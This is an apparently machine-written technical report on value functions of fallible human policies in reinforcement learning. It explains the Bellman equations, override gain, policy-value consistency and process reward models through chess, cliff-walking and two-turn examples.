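# Value functions of non-optimal policies in assisting people and overriding their actions

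## Policies, value functions and the two Bellman equations

Many computer systems help a person with one step of a task and leave the other steps to the person. A lane-keeping system corrects the steering for a second, and then the driver carries on. A chess program suggests a move, and the player must find the next one alone. To choose its help, such an assistant needs to estimate how good each action is, which depends on what follows the action. This is usually estimated by assuming that every later action will be the best one available. An assistant that is about to hand back control can instead estimate how things will go if the person makes the later choices, mistakes included. In reinforcement learning, the study of how to choose actions in sequence to collect the most reward, the expected result of always choosing the best action from some point on is called the optimal value, and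 the expected result of the person's own choices is called the value of the person's policy.

The gap between the two is easy to see in chess, where engines (chess-playing programs) are now far stronger than any human. Suppose an engine recommends giving up a knight for an attack that wins by force, provided the attacker finds eight exact moves. A beginner who takes the advice and misses the third move is left a knight down. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to an unstated assumption that optimal moves will follow the recommended one, and tests a remedy on human players. According to *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024), people commonly borrow an engine's move and then fail to follow it up.

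Engine scores rest on the same assumption. The developers of Stockfish, the strongest engine, equate a score of +1.0, nominally one pawn's advantage, with a 50% chance of winning, based on games Stockfish played against itself. The chess site Lichess converts engine scores with a formula based on games between players rated 2300, far above the ordinary player, and its formula gives about 59% for +1.0. (The percentages are not directly comparable. Lichess puts a level position at 50%, so it in effect counts a draw as half a win. Counted that way, Stockfish's own figure would be nearer 75%, if the side that is ahead hardly ever loses.) Neither conversion takes account of who is actually playing, as *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) points out. That paper also reports positions that an engine scores as equal but in which one side does better when people play, and the same side does better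 in separate groups of players. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) finds that an engine playing at a rating of 1500 turns good positions into points more reliably than people rated between 1500 and 1520, so playing strength is not the only difference that matters.

A simple model in Barthelemy (2025), *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, gives a rough sense of the size of the effect. The chance that a player finds the best move depends on its margin over the second-best move, relative to how finely the player can discriminate between moves. Barthelemy sets this threshold at 10 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) for an expert and 100 for a beginner. With a margin of 50 centipawns, the expert has a 99% chance of choosing the best move and the beginner 62%. An engine's score assumes that both sides play a whole line of best moves, so the chances multiply. Over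 eight half-moves, four by each side, with the same margin every time, play follows the line to the end about 95% of the time at the expert setting and about 2% at the beginner setting. The skill settings are only order-of-magnitude estimates, so these percentages are unreliable, but the chance of following the line does fall with each additional move.

### Markov decision processes and policies

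A Markov decision process, the standard formal setting for these problems, describes a task as a series of turns. On each turn the task is in some state $s$ and the decision maker takes an action $a$. The decision maker then receives a reward $R(s,a)$, a number that may be negative, and the task moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters.

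In the version of chess that Narayanan and colleagues use, a state is a board position, an action is a legal move, and the only reward comes at the end of the game: 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. This framework allows only one decision maker, so the transition probabilities must account for the opponent's replies and everything else the player does not control.

What the decision maker tries to make large is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on:

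$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. Suppose a corridor has three cells and a reward of 1 for stepping out at the far end. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a walker who heads straight for the exit has a return of 1 from the last cell, 0.9 from the middle one and 0.81 from the first, so a shorter route has a higher return. With $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts, and with $\gamma = 1$ delay doesn't reduce the return. Narayanan and colleagues set $\gamma = 1$ for chess, where the return stays finite because every game ends. In a task that could go on forever, the undiscounted sum might be infinite.

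A policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. Acting optimally and choosing by coin toss are both policies. The person's policy, $\pi^H$, describes how the person actually behaves, which need not be sensible or even deliberate. But the probabilities must stay the same for a given state. A chess player who tires in the third hour, or who plays recklessly after a blunder, has no fixed policy over board positions alone, so a modeller must either add fatigue and temper to the state or accept an approximation.

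### What a value function measures

The value function of a policy gives the expected return from a state when that policy makes every choice:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, G \mid s_0 = s \,\right]$$

The action-value function, usually called the Q-function, fixes the first action and leaves the rest to the policy:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, G \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a \,\right]$$

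The action $a$ need not be one that the policy would ever choose. $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the answer to a what-if question: take $a$ once, return to the old habits, and see what comes of it on average. The difference between the two functions is the advantage,

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s),$$

which Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes as the benefit of picking $a$ and then switching to the policy, compared with following the policy all along. Since $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the average of the action values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action, the advantages average out to zero under the same weights. So unless the actions that a policy uses in a state are all equally good, at least one of them is better than the policy's average there and at least one is worse.

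Two sets of value functions matter for an assistant. The optimal values, $V^*$ and $Q^*$, are the highest that any policy can reach. A finite Markov decision process always has at least one optimal policy, and all its optimal policies share the same $V^*$ and $Q^*$. The person's values, $V^H$ and $Q^H$, are the value functions of $\pi^H$, and they can never exceed the optimal ones. $V^H(s)$ is the return, on the task's true reward, that the person's behaviour will produce on average from $s$. It does not measure the person's opinion of the state or how much they want to be there. For example, a player may feel sure of winning from a position in which players of that standard win one game in ten and lose the rest, but $V^H$ is still 0.1. The advantage for the person's policy, $Q^H(s,a) - V^H(s)$, is the expected gain from replacing the person's choice once with $a$, and this report calls it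 the override gain, $\Delta^H(s,a)$, from here on.

### The Bellman equations

Computing a value function straight from its definition would mean averaging over every possible future. The equations that carry the name of Richard Bellman, the mathematician who developed dynamic programming in the 1950s, avoid this by relating the value of each state to the values of the states one step later. The Bellman expectation equation holds for the value function of any policy, good or bad:

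$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \left[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\pi}(s') \right]$$

The square bracket is $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state the action leads to. The outer sum averages this quantity over the actions, weighted by the policy's probability of taking each one. If a player would blunder in this position one time in three, the blunder has a weight of one third in the average, and $V^{\pi}(s')$ already accounts for blunders on later turns.

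The Bellman optimality equation has a maximum where the average was:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \left[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \right]$$

The same replacement works for action values. For any policy,

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q^{\pi}(s',a'),$$

while for the optimal values

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

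No policy appears in the optimality equations. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls this a policy-independent form, and it allows an engine to compute its recommendation without knowing anything about the player. The equations also assume that every later action is optimal. The maximum at the next state contains another maximum at the state after that, and so on to the end of the task, so $Q^*(s,a)$ gives no weight to later mistakes.

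The optimal value function $V^*$ satisfies both equations, because the expectation equation holds for every policy and an optimal policy puts all its probability on maximising actions. A fallible person's value function $V^H$ satisfies only the expectation equation. The person does not always take a maximising action, so when $V^H$ is substituted into the optimality equation, the right-hand side is larger than the left in at least one state. The optimality equation has only one solution, $V^*$, provided that $\gamma$ is below 1 or the task is sure to end.

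The two equations also pose different computing problems. Finding $V^{\pi}$ for a given policy is called policy evaluation. With $n$ states, it means solving $n$ linear equations in $n$ unknowns, which a computer can do directly if $n$ is not too large. Finding $V^*$ is called policy optimisation, and the maximum makes its equations nonlinear. A common method for either problem is to start from a guess, compute the right-hand side, use the result as the new guess and repeat. This leads to $V^{\pi}$ if the update uses the average over a fixed policy, and to $V^*$ if it uses the maximum. In one place, *Reinforcement Learning* defines the update with the average but mistakenly gives the optimal value as the limit. An assistant that needs the value of the person's policy has to use the average.

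### Two ways to model a fallible person

To evaluate the person's policy an assistant needs some model of it, and two kinds come up constantly. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, Q(s,a)\right)$$

Mistakes that lose a lot of value are therefore rarer than mistakes that lose little, and $\beta$ sets how much rarer. *Human irrationality* (2021) calls $\beta$ the rationality constant. Choice is uniformly random at $\beta = 0$ and approaches perfect as $\beta$ goes to infinity. With $\beta = 1$, a person picks the worse of two options 12% of the time if they are worth 4 and 6, and 45% of the time if they are worth 4.9 and 5.1.

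Barthelemy's chess formula is of this type. It uses engine scores in place of $Q$ and a $\beta$ ten times as high for the expert as for the beginner. The general formula doesn't specify whose action values to use. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) uses the person's own estimates, which may be wrong at first and improve with experience. The model is a crude account of real people, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) grants that it is convenient but argues for richer models.

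Behavioural cloning trains a model on records of what people did to predict what they do in each state, so it needs no theory of why they err. The Maia chess engines, which Hamade and colleagues use to stand in for weaker players, were trained this way on tens of millions of human games at chosen skill levels. The weakest version imitates players at about the 20th percentile on Lichess.

### The two-turn example

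A small decision problem from Dieckow and Murena (2026), *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, shows that the optimal value and the person's value can differ. The person starts in state $s_0$ and can go left or right. Going left gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the task in state $s_1$. Going right gives no reward and leads to $s_2$, where the person chooses again. There, left gives a reward of −1, right gives a reward of 1, and the task ends either way. Transitions are deterministic, and there is no discounting.

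An optimal policy goes right twice. The person in the example is inexperienced and always goes left at $s_0$, but at $s_2$ would toss a fair coin. The person never reaches $s_2$ unaided, but $V^H(s_2)$ is still well defined because a policy covers every state. No single $\beta$ describes this behaviour. Tossing a fair coin to choose between a loss of 1 and a gain of 1 requires $\beta = 0$, and with $\beta = 0$ the person would also toss a coin at $s_0$.

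Both Bellman equations work backwards from the last turn, so the calculation begins at $s_2$ and carries the results to $s_0$:

| State | Optimal value: take the maximum | Person's value: take the average |
|---|---|---|
| $s_2$ | $V^*(s_2) = \max(-1,\ 1) = 1$ | $V^H(s_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}(-1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1) = 0$ |
| $s_0$ | $V^*(s_0) = \max(0.5,\ 0 + 1) = 1$ | $V^H(s_0) = 1 \times 0.5 + 0 \times (0 + 0) = 0.5$ |

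## How actions are ranked when a fallible person acts next

In the two-turn example, the optimal values and the person's values rank different first moves highest. Going left ends the task, so no later mistake can lower its value, but the value of going right depends on who chooses at $s_2$.

| First action | Optimal value $Q^*(s_0,a)$ | Person's value $Q^H(s_0,a)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.5 | 0.5 |
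| Right | 1 | 0 |

An assistant that ranks actions by $Q^*$ and controls only the first move sends the person right. The expected return is then 0, compared with 0.5 if the person acts alone, so the override gain of going right is −0.5.

Now suppose the person picks the correct action at $s_2$ with probability $p$. Going right is then worth

$$Q^H(s_0,\text{right}) = p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-1) = 2p - 1,$$

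which exceeds 0.5 once $p$ is above 0.75. At $p = 0.9$ going right is worth 0.8, and both rankings put it first. For a Boltzmann-rational person who knows the true rewards at $s_2$, the threshold corresponds to $\beta = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 3$, or about 0.55.

The threshold also depends on how much a mistake loses. If the wrong turn at $s_2$ lost 9 instead of 1, going right would be worth $10p - 9$, and the person would have to choose correctly more than 95% of the time. If the wrong turn lost nothing, choosing correctly more than 50% of the time would be enough. $Q^*(s_0,a)$ is the same in all these cases, because an optimal decision maker never takes the wrong turn, so an assistant that knows only these values cannot tell how much the wrong turn would lose.

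### When the two rankings must agree

For any action, the gap between the optimal value and the person's value is the expected cost of the person's later mistakes:

$$Q^*(s,a) - Q^H(s,a) = \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\left[V^*(s') - V^H(s')\right]$$

If the choice of action does not affect the next state, the right-hand side is the same for every action, and subtracting the same amount from every action's value leaves their order unchanged. In a quiz with a fixed list of questions, for example, the answer to the third question does not change the fourth, so the best advice on the third is the same for a novice and an expert. The rankings also agree on the last turn of any task, and whenever $\gamma = 0$.

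Where the choice does affect later states, a large enough lead under optimal play still settles the matter. Let $D$ be the largest gap between $V^*$ and $V^H$ among the states that action $a$ can lead to, and let $b$ be a rival action. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
Q^H(s,a) &\ge Q^*(s,a) - \gamma D \\
Q^H(s,b) &\le Q^*(s,b) \\
Q^H(s,a) - Q^H(s,b) &\ge Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,b) - \gamma D
\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because an average of gaps cannot exceed the largest of them, and the second because a person's value never exceeds the optimal one. Subtracting the second from the first gives the third. So if the optimal value of $a$ exceeds that of $b$ by more than $\gamma D$, $a$ also ranks above $b$ in the person's value.

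In the two-turn example, going right leads by 0.5. The gap at $s_2$ is $1 - (2p-1) = 2 - 2p$, which falls below 0.5 when $p$ exceeds 0.75. The bound therefore recovers the exact threshold, because going left ends the task and leaves no room for mistakes. In most tasks the bound is stricter than necessary, since the person will also make mistakes after $b$ and the second line ignores them. Whether the two rankings agree depends on the difference between the average gap after $a$ and the average gap after $b$. They can agree even if the person plays badly everywhere, provided the mistakes reduce the expected return by about as much after either action.

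As the person improves, $D$ shrinks and fewer pairs of actions can swap ranks. In simulated chess games, Narayanan and colleagues replaced one move with either Stockfish's choice or the move ranked highest by the player's own value. Compared with Stockfish's choice, the latter increased wins by more than 2% for players rated 800, but by only about 0.3% for players rated 2400.

### Walking along a cliff

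The *Q-learning* section of Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (2018) gives a standard demonstration of the reversal. A walker crosses a grid 4 squares high and 12 wide, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The ten squares between those corners are a cliff. Each step has a reward of −1, except that stepping into the cliff has a reward of −100 and sends the walker back to the start. Rewards are not discounted. The shortest route runs along the cliff's edge and takes 13 steps. The route one row further away takes 15, and the route along the top row takes 17.

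Sutton and Barto compare two algorithms that learn action values from experience. After each step from state $S$ to $S'$ with reward $R$, both move their estimate of $Q(S,A)$ part of the way towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } R + \gamma \max_{a} Q(S',a) \qquad\qquad \text{SARSA: } R + \gamma\, Q(S',A')$$

$A'$ is the action the walker actually takes next. SARSA is named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. Q-learning is thus a sampled version of the Bellman optimality equation, and SARSA is a sampled version of the Bellman expectation equation. In the experiment, the walker took the action it estimated to be best 90% of the time and otherwise picked a direction at random.

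Q-learning learned the optimal values, which favour the route along the edge. But the walker still made random moves and sometimes fell, so it collected less reward per attempt than the SARSA walker, which had learned a longer route through the upper part of the grid. Since 10% of moves are random and a quarter of those point at the cliff, the walker has a 2.5% chance of falling from each of the ten squares along the edge. About one crossing in five ends in a fall, which carries a penalty of 100 and sends the walker back to the start, while the detour adds only two to four steps. By a rough calculation, the edge is the better route only if less than about 1% of moves are random. Sutton and Barto note that both algorithms would converge on the optimal route if the rate of random moves were gradually reduced to zero.

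SARSA has an advantage over an assistant, however, because it can choose a route that suits a walker who always slips at the same rate. A person may keep to the same route out of habit. If an assistant moves someone one row up from the edge and the person steps straight back down, the move wastes two steps and removes almost none of the danger, so $Q^H$ correctly ranks it low.

### Ties under perfect play

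Optimal values can also fail to rank actions. Shannon (1950) pointed out in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* that an exact evaluation of a chess position can take only three values: won, drawn or lost. For two perfect players, the smallest winning advantage is as good as mate in one. In practice, Shannon added, winning may be easy for a player who is a queen ahead and very difficult for one who is a pawn ahead.

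When rewards come only at the end of the game and are not discounted, every winning move has the same $Q^*$, but the moves can differ in value for a fallible player. If a club player would go on to win nine games in ten after one winning move and five in ten after another, and lose the rest, the moves are worth 0.9 and 0.5 to that player. This difference breaks a tie in $Q^*$ without reversing its ranking, so an assistant that favours the easier win loses nothing even by the standard of perfect play.

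Engines display finer scores than the three values that exact evaluation gives. Stockfish's score for an ordinary position reflects how often Stockfish wins from such positions against itself, so it is closer to the value of Stockfish's own policy than to $V^*$. For endgames that a tablebase (a database of exactly solved positions) covers, Stockfish breaks ties by distance. A score of 199.50 means it has found a forced route of 50 half-moves to a position the tablebase lists as won. This favours quick wins, which may still be hard for a person to find.

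Haworth's *Reference Fallible Endgame Play* (2003) proposes a way to distinguish between equally good endgame moves. Its model defines a range of artificial players, from optimal through random to those who prefer the worst move. Players between optimal and random are always at least as likely to choose a better move as a worse one. The model measures a position's difficulty by how often a player of a given skill succeeds from it.

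A person's expected score also depends on the opponent's mistakes. Jansen, in *Using Knowledge About the Opponent in Game-Tree Search* (1992), observed that a player can do better than the theoretical result, for instance by winning a drawn position, only if the opponent errs. Since people err, a person's expected score from a theoretically drawn position may well be above 0.5 against human opponents. The ranking bound relies on the person's value never exceeding the optimal one, which holds only when both values assume the same opponent. In chess, the bound therefore fails if an assistant takes $V^*$ from perfect play by both sides and $V^H$ from games between people.

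### Scoring a step by another solver's chance of success

A similar problem comes up in training language models to solve mathematics problems in written steps. The state is the problem and the steps so far, an action is the next step, and the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer. The value of an unfinished solution is the probability of getting the answer right from there, which depends on which solver finishes it. Researchers use these values in process reward models, which score individual steps to train a solver or to choose which unfinished solution to extend.

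Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, score a step by how much it raises the success rate of a second solver, which they call the prover. The score is $Q^{\mu}(s,a) - V^{\mu}(s)$, where $\mu$ is the prover's policy. This is the formula for the override gain, with the prover in place of the person. They add a multiple of this score to $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, the success rate of the model they want to improve. A success rate alone credits a step for the work that came before it. In one of their examples, a search guided only by success rates keeps a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05, because that step follows a promising start. The search discards another step that raises the chance by 0.20, because that one follows a poorer start.

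The prover should be neither too strong nor too weak. One way to make a stronger prover is to let the original model try $K$ times and count a success if any attempt is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, the prover succeeds with probability $1 - (1-q)^K$. Suppose the model would succeed 10% of the time after one candidate step and 30% of the time after another:

| Prover | Success after the worse step | Success after the better step | Difference |
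|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Best of 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Best of 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

With 32 attempts the prover nearly always succeeds after either step, so the difference almost vanishes. A very weak prover fails after either step, so it also shows little difference. Even a prover of suitable strength would pull the original model's training in conflicting directions if it ranked steps very differently from that model.

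Setlur and colleagues tested this on three versions of Google's Gemma 2 model, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, which they first trained on the MATH set of mathematics problems. They sampled many continuations from unfinished solutions, counted the successes and trained a verifier to predict the result. When they searched for solutions with the smallest model, the best-of-4 prover beat both best-of-2 and best-of-32. They also used the three models as provers for one another. The 9-billion model was the best prover for the 2-billion model, and the 27-billion model was the best prover for the 9-billion model. But the 27-billion model did better with the weaker 9-billion model as its prover than with itself.

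Searching with these scores was over 8% more accurate than generating whole solutions and using a verifier of final answers to pick one. The saving in computation is less clear, because it is given as 1.5 to 5 times in the paper's abstract and 5 to 10 times in its results section. In reinforcement learning, the scores raised accuracy by more than 7% over rewards for the final answer alone, and training needed about a sixth as much data. When the training reward was a strong prover's success rate instead of the change in it, models learned only to rephrase the question. Every rephrasing earned a high score because a strong prover can still solve a rephrased problem.

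When an assistant ranks actions, the person who will act next fills the prover's role. The assistant cannot replace that person with a more informative prover, but it does not need to. If a strong player would win after either of two moves, the moves should have nearly equal values, and the assistant has no reason to interfere.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that if a learner receives any policy's advantage as its reward at every step, the policy that maximises the total is also optimal for the original task. This is consistent with the ranking reversal because the learner controls every step. In the two-turn example, going right at $s_0$ has an advantage of −0.5 under the person's policy, and going right again at $s_2$ has an advantage of +1. A learner in charge of both turns goes right twice, since the total of 0.5 beats the 0 from going left.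 An assistant in charge of only the first turn would get just the −0.5 from going right. The result does not hold when Q-values are used as rewards, because summing them counts later rewards again at each step. Jia and colleagues construct a task where this leads to a policy whose total reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least 1/3 below the optimum.

### A step's value and its correctness

Much of the work since 2025 concerns the difference between a valuable step and a correct one. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained step scorers on labels from three sources: sampling continuations of each step to see whether they reached the right answer, asking a language model whether the step was correct, and human annotators. They then tested the scorers on finding the first error in a solution and on choosing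 the best of eight solutions.

| Source of labels | Training examples | Finding the first error (F1 score) | Accuracy when choosing from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The F1 score here combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on flawless ones. Sampled continuations came last at finding errors and first at choosing solutions. The second result is weak evidence, because the three scorers were within one percentage point of each other and a simple majority vote among the eight answers beat them all, at 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the mismatch partly to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty steps, which earn credit when choosing among finished solutions but not in the error-finding test.

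*SCAN* (2025) describes labels from continuations as measuring the completing model's ability to reach the answer. As measures of whether a step is correct, these labels can be wrong in two ways. On hard problems the model may fail even after a correct step, so *GenPRM* (2025) varies the number of continuations with the problem's difficulty. According to *Beyond the First Error* (2025), models that check their own work can recover from a wrong step, so the wrong step gets credit. These effects are faults when the goal is to detect mistakes, but an assistant deciding what to suggest would want them in its estimate of $Q^H$, as long as the continuations resemble the person's. A sound chess move that the player cannot follow up deserves a low score, and a slightly unsound one that leads to easy positions may deserve a high one.

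Sampling continuations also gives noisy estimates and takes a lot of computation. With eight continuations and a true success rate of 50%, the estimate has a standard error of about 18 percentage points. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) therefore treats the result as a count of successes out of a number of trials instead of an exact target. In *Beyond the First Error*, sampling eight continuations for each of nearly a million steps took about 23,000 hours on A100 graphics processors. *ProbePO* (2026) reduces the computation by sampling at only a few steps, which it picks using a measure of uncertainty that takes little computation. This relies on earlier evidence that the chance of success changes sharply at a few steps and barely changes at most others.

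All these methods need to restart many times from the same unfinished solution. That is easy with text, but *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) points out that a physical robot cannot return to an earlier state at will. Restarting is also a problem with people, because a player who tries the same position eight times will remember the earlier attempts.

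## When a policy agrees with its own value function

In the two-turn example, the person goes left at $s_0$, and by the person's own action values left is the better move there, worth 0.5 against 0. At $s_2$ the person tosses a coin, although right is worth 1 and left −1. Narayanan and colleagues use the term policy-value consistency for the property that holds at $s_0$ and fails at $s_2$. A policy is consistent in a state if every action it might take there is the best one, or tied for best, by the policy's own Q-function:

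$$\pi(a \mid s) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \max_{a'} Q^{\pi}(s,a')$$

An equivalent condition is $V^{\pi}(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, because $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the average of $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ weighted by the policy's action probabilities, and an average equals the maximum only if every value below the maximum has zero weight. For a person's policy, consistency in a state means that no single override there has a positive gain.

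Narayanan and colleagues point out that a suboptimal policy is inconsistent with its own value function. A fallible person's $V^H$ always satisfies the Bellman expectation equation, but the person's actions do not maximise $Q^H$. A chess player may sincerely pick the move that looks best and still be inconsistent, since $Q^H$ does not depend on the player's beliefs.

### Consistency in every state

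In a finite task with $\gamma$ below 1, a policy that is consistent in every state is optimal. If $V^{\pi}(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ in every state, then $V^{\pi}$ satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, which has only one solution. *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model* (Littman and Szepesvári, 1996) defines an optimal policy as one that is consistent in every state, then shows that its value function is the optimal one.

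The equation has only one solution. Suppose two value functions solve it, and let $d$ be the largest difference between them in any state. Replacing one function with the other on the right-hand side changes the value of each action by at most $\gamma d$. The maximum of several numbers cannot change by more than the largest change among them, so the left-hand sides also differ by at most $\gamma d$. Hence $d \le \gamma d$, which is possible only if $d = 0$. An update that shrinks all distances by at least a fixed factor is called a contraction.

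Without discounting, the result can fail in a task that might never end. Suppose a person gets a reward of 0 for each turn spent in a room and −1 for leaving, and always leaves at once. Staying one more turn and then leaving also totals −1, so the policy agrees with its own value function, even though staying forever would total 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, waiting one turn before leaving gives −0.9, which is better than leaving at once, so the policy no longer agrees with its value function.

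### The performance difference lemma

The advantages of one policy, added up along the path of another, give the exact difference between the two policies' values:

$$V^{\pi'}(s_0) - V^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t A^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

This is the performance difference lemma, which *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) credits to Howard (1960) and to Kakade and Langford (2002). The proof in *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) writes each advantage as the expected value of $r_t + \gamma V^{\pi}(s_{t+1}) - V^{\pi}(s_t)$. In the discounted sum, the $V^{\pi}(s_{t+1})$ term from one turn cancels the $-V^{\pi}(s_{t+1})$ term from the next. This leaves only the rewards, which add up to $V^{\pi'}(s_0)$, and the first term, $-V^{\pi}(s_0)$.

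In the two-turn example, the two moves right have advantages of −0.5 and +1. These add up to 0.5, the difference between the optimal value of 1 and the person's value of 0.5.

The policy improvement theorem follows directly. If the actions of $\pi'$ have an average advantage of at least zero under $\pi$ in every state, every term in the sum is non-negative in expectation, so $\pi'$ is at least as good as $\pi$ from every starting state. It is strictly better from any state where the average advantage is positive. Switching to the action with the highest $Q^{\pi}$ in every state therefore never makes a policy worse.

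The lemma also covers policies that are slightly inconsistent. If the best action's advantage is at most $\delta$ in every state, the policy's value is within $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ of the optimum. In an undiscounted game, the limit is $\delta$ times the number of moves. If no single override would raise a chess player's expected score by more than 0.01, the player's expected score over 40 moves could still be up to 0.4 lower than an optimal player's against the same opponent.

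### Mistakes that the person's own path does not reveal

Records of the person in the two-turn example contain only one choice, at $s_0$, and that choice is consistent. An assistant that tested for consistency wherever it had seen the person act would find no problem, although the person gets half the optimal return. The shortfall can be arbitrarily large. If the rewards at $s_2$ were −100 and 100, a coin toss there would still average 0 and going left would still be consistent, but the optimal return would be 100.

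The optimal values do reveal the problem at $s_0$. The lemma also works with the policies' roles exchanged, and *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* states it in that form, with the states that one policy visits and the action values of the other. For a person and an optimal policy it becomes

$$V^*(s_0) - V^H(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^H}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \left(V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right)\right].$$

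The only term in the example is $1 - 0.5$, the loss from going left when perfect play would follow. So under $Q^*$, a person's whole shortfall can be found on the path the person takes, whereas under $Q^H$, part of it may be in states the person never sees. But correcting only the move at $s_0$ lowers the return to 0, as the previous section showed.

The common shortcut of averaging advantages over the states that the old policy visits can go wrong for the same reason. *Muesli* (2021), a paper on methods for training policies, splits the true difference between two policies into this average and a correction for the change in which states are visited. For going right twice, the average over the states the person visits is −0.5, because the person never visits $s_2$, and the correction is +1. *Muesli* warns about the opposite case, in which a new policy looks better on the old states but leads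 more often to states where it hasn't been trained.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which is used to infer what someone wants from what they do, uses consistency as a condition on the unknown reward. It too has little evidence to use in states the person never visits.

### Policy iteration by hand

Policy iteration turns the improvement theorem into an algorithm. Each round computes the current policy's values with the expectation equation, then switches to the action with the highest value in every state. Starting from the person's policy in the two-turn example, it runs as follows:

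| Round | $V(s_0)$ | $V(s_2)$ | Left and right at $s_0$ | Left and right at $s_2$ | Change to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 and 0 | −1 and 1 | Go right at $s_2$ |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 and 1 | −1 and 1 | Go right at $s_0$ |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 1 | −1 and 1 | None |

The first round corrects the policy at $s_2$ but doesn't change it at $s_0$, since going right at $s_0$ still looks bad when a coin toss follows. The return from $s_0$ stays the same because the improved policy still never reaches $s_2$. The second round evaluates the corrected policy, and going right at $s_0$ now has the higher value. In the third round the policy is consistent in both states and therefore optimal.

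The algorithm always stops in a finite discounted task. After the first round, every policy it produces picks a single action in each state, and there are finitely many such policies. A round that finds an inconsistency raises the value of at least one state and lowers none, so no policy can be produced twice.

An assistant that overrode every move the person made with the action that maximises $Q^H$ would carry out exactly one round of policy improvement. In the example, it would keep choosing left at $s_0$ and collect 0.5, even though it would be in control at $s_2$ and would go right there. This is because its values would still describe a person acting alone.

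### A person who foresees their own mistakes

The coin-tossing person has a fixed policy, and the values follow from it. For a Boltzmann-rational person, a modeller must first decide which action values go into the formula. One option is $Q^*$, as if the person expected to make no more mistakes. The other is the person's own $Q^H$, in which case policy and value define each other:

$$\pi^H(a \mid s) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, Q^H(s,a)\right), \qquad V^H(s) = \sum_a \pi^H(a \mid s)\, Q^H(s,a)$$

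This circularity causes no problem if the task has a last turn. On that turn, the action values are the rewards, which determine the choice probabilities and therefore the value of the state. Those state values then determine the action values one turn earlier, and so on back to the start. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses this backward calculation to plan for a robot that shares a task with such a person. Its update averages over the person's likely actions instead of taking a maximum, as the usual update does, and the person's action values include the robot's planned responses.

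In the two-turn example, the calculation at $s_2$ gives

$$V^H(s_2) = \frac{e^{\beta} - e^{-\beta}}{e^{\beta} + e^{-\beta}} = \tanh \beta.$$

Going right at $s_0$ is therefore better than the 0.5 for going left once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.55, the threshold from the previous section. The difference now is that the person at $s_0$ also takes this into account. The table compares such a person with one who has the same $\beta$ but chooses by $Q^*$:

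| $\beta$ | $V^H(s_2)$ | Goes right at $s_0$, foreseeing mistakes | Expected return | Goes right at $s_0$, choosing by $Q^*$ | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 48% | 0.353 | 52% | 0.341 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 57% | 0.648 | 62% | 0.663 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 82% | 0.904 | 82% | 0.905 |

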